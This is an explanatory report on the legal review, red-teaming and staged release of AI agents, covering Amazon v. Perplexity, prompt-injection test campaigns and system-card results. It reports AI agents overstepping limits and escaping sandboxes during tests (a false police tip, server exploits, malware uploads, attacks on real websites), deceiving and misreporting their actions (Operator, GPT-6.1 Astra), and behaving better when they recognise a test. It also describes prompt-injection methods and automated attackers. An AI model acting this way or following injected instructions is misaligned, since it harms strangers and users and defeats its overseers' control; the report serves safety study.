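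An agent may also have to identify itself, both to people and to websites. Cowork's label lets the recipients of an email know that AI helped to produce it. Agents usually identify themselves to websites through the user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends to describe itself. An accurate string is easy to add, but it lets a website block the agent. Identification is therefore hard to separate from whether an agent may enter a website that forbids automated access, and Amazon and Perplexity have argued about both for more than a year.

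### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon prohibits "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before suing the company. Perplexity agreed but resumed when it released Comet in 2025.

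Judge Smith records that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and told the company again afterwards. Perplexity still decided not to use a string that would identify the assistant as an agent. According to PPC Land, Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to get around it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string to avoid the block.

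Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. The federal act lets a business sue anyone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation and obtains information, if this causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon called the conduct of Perplexity's Comet trespass by "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of trying to stop customers from using their own assistants. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Amazon had launched its own agents that year.

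When Comet came out, the closest precedent favoured Amazon. In a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts on one page, the same appeals court held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if users had shared their passwords. It also held that continuing to access the platform after a formal demand to stop was unauthorised. No court had applied that rule to an AI agent before this dispute, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

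District Judge Maxine Chesney first indicated that the case was close, then granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from those parts of the site and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect because the appeals court suspended it on 16 March, a day before it was due to start, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports.

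PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued in its appeal that the injunction would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology their users had chosen. On 4 August, three judges vacated the injunction, mainly because of how they interpreted "access" to a computer. The act punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation. That word implies a person or a company, and Judge Smith reasoned that the assistant is a tool. The court therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had used the assistant to enter Amazon's computers.

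The court drew its technical facts from a brief by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and four other organisations. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant then reads the page and may send information about it to Perplexity's servers, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

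The court distinguished the Power Ventures case because the judges there had assumed access without discussing it and focused on authorisation. It also noted that the act is mainly a criminal statute, so courts must resolve real ambiguity against liability. On Amazon's reading, customers might have committed a crime by helping Comet enter the store. The court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

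The ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide what would happen if Perplexity controlled the assistant more closely, or whether the company could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does. They added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A court could also reach a different conclusion about who accessed the site if the agent's browser runs in the developer's own data centre, because the developer's computers then contact the shop directly.

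Amazon asked for a rehearing in August, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, because the judges limited their decision to the facts before them. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

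Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. It told Muse's users in a pop-up that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had accepted. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said before the block that secure storage lets Muse use passwords without seeing them. So even a developer that would win under the computer-fraud act can't promise users that its agent will work on a given website.

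A lawyer reviewing Comet before its release would have had an unfavourable precedent, an explicit refusal from Amazon and no ruling on agents. The cautious advice would have been to exclude Amazon until it agreed. Perplexity could also have launched with an accurate user-agent string and accepted that Amazon might block it. Perplexity did neither, which kept the feature working and led to a win on the computer-fraud claim, but also led to a lawsuit that was still going in September 2026 and an order, later lifted, to destroy data. Whichever option a company takes, reviewers can ask engineers for a switch that turns the agent off on one website without a new release. The company could then obey an injunction within minutes without shutting down the rest of the product.

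### Whom the review protects

This kind of review arguably protects the company more than the user. The company pays the reviewers, and its lawyers owe their professional duties to it. Some of the resulting safeguards mostly shift responsibility to the customer. For example, Browse with Copilot, the agent in Microsoft's Edge browser, shows first-time users a consent dialog that explains the risks they are asked to acknowledge. Microsoft warns that the feature is experimental, that hidden instructions on web pages may affect it, and that users should monitor it closely. Users who watch every step save little effort, but if they look away and something goes wrong, Microsoft can point to the warning.

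But fear of a lawsuit can lead to changes that help users. The same browser agent cannot visit gambling sites or other sites that Microsoft considers high-risk, and users can watch its actions in real time and take control. A lawyer worried about unauthorised payments has good reason to insist on a spending limit, even if the lawyer only wants to protect the employer.

This incentive is strongest when the harm is likely to lead to a lawsuit, a fine or the loss of a business customer, and much weaker when many people each lose a small amount. Few users would sue over £40 of unwanted boiler cover, so a purely legal review might accept that risk and add a line to the terms of service.

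A safeguard protects users better if it limits what the agent can do, because it works even if they read nothing. For example, Cowork cannot go beyond its user's existing permissions. The consent dialog in Browse with Copilot is much weaker, since it helps only people who read it and then keep watching the agent.

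## Red-teaming and safety tests of agents

A legal reviewer can require a bill-paying agent to ask for approval before it pays anyone new. The developer has to send the agent forged emails to learn whether it still asks after reading one. The large model companies now run such tests on a large scale and publish some results in system cards, although few agents have their own card.

### How a test campaign works

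Testers start by listing everything the agent can read and do. The bill-paying agent can read the whole mailbox and any page of the supplier's website, and it can send messages, fill in forms and spend money. The lists are especially long for browser agents. Anthropic says any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script could contain hostile instructions. Testers are unlikely to try an attack route that is missing from the lists.

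They then choose which harms to look for. Some tests check whether the agent will help a user commit a crime such as fraud, and others check whether a stranger can hijack the agent while it works for an honest user. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers both, with tests of malicious coding and computer use, automated influence campaigns and prompt injection.

Some tests involve no attacker. An unofficial summary by hugobowne, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, gives results from Anthropic's tests for destructive actions, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time and the later Mythos Preview 0.8%. But when testers wrote the opening of the model's response, Mythos Preview still acted destructively in 18% to 25% of coding tests. Anthropic has also used simulated workplaces to check whether agents alter records or hide code changes. For each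 harm, testers need a definition of failure they can check, such as "enters the date of birth in an optional box" rather than the vaguer "leaks personal data".

Testers next need an environment in which the agent can fail without hurting anyone. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one built around an imaginary assistant that sends and retrieves email. The attacker controls an incoming message and succeeds if the assistant sends back the user's private information. For the bill-paying agent, testers would need the dummy supplier's website and a mailbox containing a forged bill.

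People and software then attack the agent to find weaknesses. Google DeepMind (2025) considers doing this by hand slow and inefficient, so it built a system that attacks Gemini continuously. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that learns by trial and error. The attacker drafts a hostile message, a simulator shows how the target agent would respond, and the attacker revises the message. In one test, an email planted in the user's inbox led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

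OpenAI later built a stronger automated attacker called GPT-Red. On scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI-powered vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the machine and could practise on a simulated version first, as a real attacker might.

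Human testers are still useful because they can look for failures that automated tests weren't programmed to find. A person might cut the connection halfway through a payment and discover that the agent pays twice. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used difficult requests from human red-teamers as well as requests drawn from real use.

Testers score a run by comparing what happened in the environment with the definition of failure. They cannot rely on the agent's final message, because a hijacked agent might pay a thief and then tell the user that the electricity bill is settled. The organisers of one large public competition therefore asked attackers both to carry out the attack and to hide it from the user.

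When developers find a fault, they can retrain the model, add software that screens what it reads or does, or remove one of its permissions. These fixes have different side effects. Training a bill-paying agent to be suspicious may make it refuse genuine bills, while limiting it to saved payees makes the user add each new supplier by hand. After a fix, developers therefore have to retest ordinary tasks as well as repeat the attacks.

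Testers also have to keep old attacks so they can rerun them, a practice called regression testing. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks (messages that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from earlier test periods, and then launched new automated attacks. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a similar routine, in which attacks run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

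### What an attack success rate means

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. If 12 of 400 forged emails lead the agent to pay the wrong account, the rate is 3%.

A rate that sounds low can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. Anthropic's announcement about its browser agent, as reposted by OwnYourAI, gives a rate of 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose that each attack on an agent has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that 100 attacks in a row all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

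1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Sending 100 emails costs a criminal almost nothing, and the criminal may need only one success.

The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude from a clean result. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so after 300 clean trials the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately. To rule out a fault that appears once in 500 runs, testers would need around 1,500 clean runs.

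Attempts in real tests are usually not independent. According to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.6 on the first attempt 17.8% of the time when it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% by the eighth, but it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and attacks almost always failed in others. An agent with a good average result can therefore still fail nearly every time on a task that a user relies on it for.

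### Results in recent system cards

The cards report rates for different products, attackers and numbers of attempts. The Claude figures below come from VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Model | What the testers attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
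| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
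| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Attacks typed directly into chat | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Instructions hidden in content the agent reads | 3.77% |

Newer models seem harder to hijack. In Gray Swan's test, the rate was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, and the rate in coding tests fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5. The browser result for Opus 5 is impressive but rests on only 129 scenarios. If each counted as one independent trial, the true rate could still be about 2.3%.

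The two rates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of about 75. The second is the relevant one for an agent that reads email from strangers, and a buyer who saw only the first might think the problem was almost solved.

The table does not show that Claude is safer than GPT, because a company that builds a better attacker will get worse scores. OpenAI generated the direct attacks on Sol with GPT-Red, which it had trained to find weaknesses. Anthropic has a similar problem when it compares its own models over time, because a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist once developers have trained against it. It partly deals with this by using several kinds of attacker. The contents list of one of its cards shows separate results for outside red-teamers, attackers that adapt to the defences, and a live bug bounty, which rewards people who find working attacks. Anthropic also separates coding,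 computer use and browser use.

OpenAI's September 2026 card describes GPT-6 Astra as much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. OpenAI also strengthened protections against unauthorised actions before the release. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of OpenAI's tests and Astra in none. However, outside evaluators saw Astra create fake identities and attempt simulated attacks on open-source maintainers. According to Socket, which sells software security products, OpenAI included these findings in the card but left them out of its launch announcement.

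Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists sections in their system card on prompt injection, sandbox escapes and tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A test of how Fable handles a request to break into a computer therefore does not show how Mythos would handle it.

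Comparable figures for Google's Gemini 4 are harder to find. Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a security vendor's article, says that Gemini 4 Argon screens requests in real time and has been generally available to developers since October 2026. It would be useful to know how often attacks get past that screening when the model works as an agent.

Companies were already testing these risks in 2025. OpenAI's July system card for ChatGPT agent reported that the agent ignored about 95% of the irrelevant instructions planted in one set of browser tests. Google's October model card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use covered misuse by users, mistakes by the model and prompt injection. Google also offered developers a separate safety service that checked each proposed action before the agent took it. Such a check can stop a bad payment even if the model has accepted the forged email, so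 testers need to measure the model both with and without the check.

### Outside testers

Government institutes, private firms, non-profit groups and members of the public also test agents. They can find faults the developer missed, though the developer usually decides what access they get.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It found two security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the remote computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A test of the model alone or a conventional security test would probably have missed this attack, because it depended on both the software flaws and the model following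 hostile instructions.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute access to non-public prototypes and internal details, and received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Such access lets testers find faults faster, but it also makes their results depend on cooperation that an independent critic would not get.

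Public competitions have far more testers. In spring 2025, Gray Swan and the UK institute ran one in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. More than 60,000 succeeded, about one in 30. Most of the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Participants were competing for prize money, so they had little reason to keep trying attacks that weren't working or to study ordinary failures such as a duplicate payment.

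Taxpayers fund the government institutes, while developers commonly pay private testers and bug-bounty hunters. AI companies helped sponsor the 2025 competition. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, says it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models. A paid tester may hope for another contract, which could make harsh findings awkward to report. The Illinois audit law bars fees that depend on the findings, but it covers auditors of safety frameworks, not ordinary red-teaming contracts.

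Testers often have little time, while attackers can keep working for months after release. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 outside testers spent some 5,000 hours on GPT-5, an average of at most about 12.5 hours each. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in 2025. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published report.

These testers usually cannot delay a release. The government institutes have worked under voluntary agreements, and a contractor can only report a fault and urge the company to fix it. They have some influence, because a company that ignores a serious warning risks embarrassment if the fault later causes harm and the warning becomes public. They have less influence if the contract keeps the findings secret or the company does not name its testers. For example, the AI Agent Index records that Google mentions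 outside raters who red-team the Gemini app but does not identify them.

### When testing harms outsiders

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form, but no one had asked it to deceive the police.

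Anthropic's instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Any list of forbidden actions has this weakness, because its author has to foresee each harmful one. It would have been safer to let the agent read pages but use software to block everything it tried to send, unless the testers had specifically approved it.

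Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police website had marked it as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. The department still called the delay "unacceptable" and asked for stronger safeguards, in a statement carried by CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) on the day Anthropic published its own account. The spam filter was not part of Anthropic's test plan, so it was largely luck that no detective spent time on the tip.

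The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It described the real-world impact as minimal, but outsiders can do little to check this because it withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses.

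In July, Anthropic disclosed more serious incidents, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released products, which is normal when testers want to measure a model's full abilities.

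During supposedly sealed tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran the malware before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI's agents allegedly entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without permission during a cybersecurity test, and an AI safety group sued OpenAI over it.

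After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added a classifier to monitor tests as they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, and can block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent tests and found several badly configured sandboxes, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

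This classifier might not have caught the false tip, because Anthropic had meant Claude to be on the live web and a police form is an ordinary web page. In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That protects strangers, but testers now have to build convincing copies of websites, and an agent may behave differently on a copy. A reasonable compromise would be to test agents on recordings of real pages and limit live tests to websites whose owners have agreed.

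Independent developers face the same risk with fewer safeguards. A bill-paying agent tested on a real supplier's website could accidentally make a payment or sign up for a service, and its developer probably has no system to search the logs for such actions.

### What tests miss

Attackers adapt to defences, so a test with a fixed list of attacks understates an agent's vulnerability. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google has warned that adaptive attacks can make basic defences ineffective. In a January 2025 experiment by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. New attacks that the testers developed for that model raised the rate to 81%.

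A product can also change after its test, for example when its developer adds a tool or removes an approval prompt. In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code's default the mode in which it chooses and runs tools without stopping for approval. A researcher later hijacked the agent by asking it to summarise a web page, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The attack relied on a chain of small steps that each seemed defensible. An approval prompt might have interrupted the chain, so a test with prompts switched on could have missed the problem.

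Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. An agent with an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step will make at least one in about 39% of 500-step tasks. Some faults also take weeks to appear. A forged email could put a false account number in the agent's memory in January, and the agent might not use it until the next bill arrives in March. A test that starts with an empty memory and ends after ten minutes cannot find this fault. Longer tests cost more, and when one fails, someone has to work out which of several hundred steps caused it.

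Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip, because the model often remarked that the situation looked like a test. According to the model's card, quoted by Willison, Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it.

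The July incidents involved the opposite mistake: the models had been led to think a real network was a simulation. That does not fully explain their behavior, because when Anthropic later edited one of the records to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Testers can compare how an agent behaves in obviously artificial versions of a scenario and in versions copied closely from real use. If it is careful only in the artificial ones, its test scores will make it look safer than it is.

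## Staged rollout and the decision to release

An agent that passes its laboratory tests may still fail when it handles a real mailbox for a distracted user, so large companies usually release agents in stages. They start with users they can watch closely and keep some of the agent's abilities switched off until they have seen how it behaves.

### The usual stages

Employees normally use the agent first, then invited testers, then subscribers to one plan or people in one country, and finally everyone. A careful company might loosen the restrictions on a bill-paying agent like this:

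| Stage | Users | Spending | Websites | When the agent asks for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | 200 employees | A company card holding £50 | Two suppliers that have agreed | Before every action |
| Invited testers | 1,000 volunteers | £100 per payment, saved payees only | Ten large suppliers | Before every form and payment |
| Paid or regional preview | Subscribers in one country | £300 per payment | Any supplier, no banking sites | Once for the whole plan, then for each new payee |
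| General release | All customers | A limit the user sets | Any site not on a blocked list | For new payees and unusual amounts |

Releasing an agent to a small group limits how many people a fault can affect, but those testers could still lose their savings if the agent has no spending limit.

During each stage, the company counts serious mistakes per session, such as duplicate payments. It can also count how often users take over from the agent and how often they refuse an approval prompt. It can't rely on complaints alone, because few users will notice mistakes such as the agent typing their date of birth into an optional box. It helps to decide before each stage which results would stop it. A team with a launch date may find reasons to excuse a payment to a stranger, which is harder to do if a rule already says that one such payment pauses the rollout.

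### Anthropic's browser agent

The rollout of Claude in Chrome, an Anthropic extension that reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser, is unusually well documented. The *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* give the dates and group sizes for 2025, and *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the general release.

| Date | Who had access | What Anthropic added |
|---|---|---|
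| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | Reading, clicking and navigating |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue while the user is in another tab |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | Work across several tabs, and a new default model |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Recurring tasks, and approval of a whole plan at once |
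| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Recorded workflows, and lists of allowed and blocked sites for businesses |
| August 2026 | General release on all paid plans | Autonomous actions for all these users, each checked by a safety classifier |

Anthropic piloted its Claude agent for Chrome with users whose plans cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). During the pilot, Anthropic blocked the agent from financial, adult and pirated-content sites, and 11.2% of the company's test attacks succeeded despite the safeguards. It later let the agent open financial sites with the user's permission, and now reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeed in its internal tests.

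Anthropic was already testing an autonomous mode in August 2025 and measured the 11.2% rate in that mode. In November it let users approve the agent's whole plan at once. With the general release, users on any paid subscription could let the agent act without approving each step. A safety classifier checks each action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, the agent still asks before certain costly or irreversible steps, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data. That update also went out in stages, to Max and Team subscribers before Pro subscribers, and the agent is off by default for large organisations.

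Anthropic weakened this rollout by often widening access and adding abilities on the same day. When it went from 1,000 to 10,000 users after three weeks, it also introduced longer tasks, which the first group had not tried. If faults had then become more common, it would have been hard to tell whether the new users or the new feature had caused them. Widening access first and adding features a week or two later would have made the results easier to interpret. The release notes also give no results from the pilot, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence Anthropic relied on when it expanded the pilot.

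### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI released Operator, its first browser agent, in January 2025 as a "research preview" for American subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Operator was supposed to ask before it bought anything. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) describes a user who asked Operator only to find the cheapest eggs at a nearby shop. It reportedly bought a dozen for $31 without approval and misreported the cost. In July 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which it also offered on cheaper plans.

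By 2026, OpenAI was also restricting particular abilities. It first gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations through its Daybreak Access programme, and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days is too short to learn much from the first group. More importantly, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It had concluded that the model might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

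Governments can also influence a rollout. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The administration was concerned about security, so this kind of staging would do little to reveal ordinary faults, such as an agent paying a bill twice.

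### Who decides, and why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, divides the release decision among three groups. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisers therefore cannot stop a release on their own, and the executives who can are also responsible for the company's revenue.

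On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had found what it considered high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the user's request without checking back.

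The model did worse than its predecessor on two alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that one tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. An agent asked to pay one bill would fail the first kind of test if it also paid a bill from last week's reminder because it looked overdue. It would fail the second if it then told the user that it had made only one payment. The two faults are worse together because many users will rely on the agent's report to discover the extra payment.

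*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had also become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when a supplier's payment page fails to load and the agent tries again, but it may also lead an agent to look for a way around a spending limit.

The decision is good evidence that a safety test can stop a major release at a large company. OpenAI gave up a planned launch, although it soon released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It also had a reason to appear cautious, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and faced pressure over how people could abuse their models. The case provides little evidence of how often companies hold back ordinary agent features, which rarely attract this much attention.

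OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the three stages a model now goes through: research in isolated environments, use by staff and external release. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, it may stop training or withhold the release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

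Once staff can use a model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment, and how easily people and software can monitor it, before staff can use it outside the isolated environment. Some tests recreate past coding sessions to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test for GPT-6 Astra that could block staff use. Before external release, the company tests the model again and reviews alerts from the staff stage.

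This process is more demanding than a single test before launch, but "enough evidence" is still a matter of judgement. The *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI will not deploy a highly capable model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. A comparison with the previous model, as in the two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on, is easier to apply, but a model can improve on a poor predecessor and still be unsafe.

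### What a pilot can find

Suppose the bill-paying agent makes a serious mistake, such as paying a stranger, once in 10,000 sessions. The chance that a pilot of 5,000 sessions shows this mistake at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 39%.

If an agent makes a particular mistake in one of every 10,000 sessions, a small pilot will probably end without a single case. If customers then run a million sessions a day, the mistake will happen about 100 times a day. The company would need about 30,000 pilot sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

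A pilot is much better for finding common faults than rare ones. If the agent fills in an unnecessary box once in 100 sessions, 5,000 sessions will produce about 50 examples. Engineers can compare these to find the cause, then check whether the fault becomes rarer after a fix. A fault that appears only once in 5,000 sessions is far less informative, partly because its true rate could be anywhere from about one in 900 to one in 200,000 (95% confidence interval).

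The calculation also assumes someone notices every mistake. If users and monitoring software catch only half of them, the chance of discovering the rare fault in 5,000 sessions falls to about 22%.

Running a pilot for longer can partly make up for a small group. If Anthropic's first 1,000 users had each run one session a day for three weeks, they would have produced 21,000 sessions, enough for an 88% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions. But sessions from the same person tend to resemble each other. Someone who pays the same electricity company every month will never trigger a fault that appears only on another supplier's website, however long the pilot lasts.

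Early users may also differ from later ones. People who join a waiting list for an experimental agent and pay $100 a month or more probably know more about software than the average customer and watch the agent more closely. They may notice a payment to the wrong person that a busy parent would approve. Few criminals will write emails aimed at an agent with 1,000 users, but an agent with ten million is a much better target. A pilot with no successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that the agent can resist prompt injection.

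These limits are a good reason to keep a spending cap after a clean pilot. The cap reduces the damage from undiscovered faults, and the company can raise it as evidence builds up.

### Whether a "research preview" is fair to its users

Joshi objects to companies that call agents "research previews" or "prototypes" while including them in expensive subscriptions. The label seems to let a company profit from an early release and avoid accountability when something goes wrong. Customers pay to find the agent's faults and may bear the losses too. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, goes further and doubts that anyone can build a safe browser agent of this kind. If he is right, a preview exposes people to a problem that more testing will not solve. He does credit Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks.

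The main argument for staged rollout is that controlled use reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way out. OpenAI paused access because the model's behaviour included failures that its existing tests had missed.

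OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI recreated a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor and then restored limited access.

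This supports small, closely monitored trials more than it supports selling previews to the public. OpenAI's own employees found the faults, and the company could stop the trial at once. The trial still affected outsiders. The model posted a result on a public GitHub page, although its instructions said to share results only on Slack. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already copied the method. The copying did little harm, but a payment or a leaked bank statement would have been just as hard to undo.

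A preview seems fair if the company limits what users can lose and tells them plainly which faults it knows about. A bill-paying agent with a £100 limit and a promise to refund mistaken payments could reasonably go to volunteers. But the volunteers cannot consent for the strangers whose websites and inboxes the agent reaches, so the company should also restrict whom the agent can contact.

### Switching off an agent

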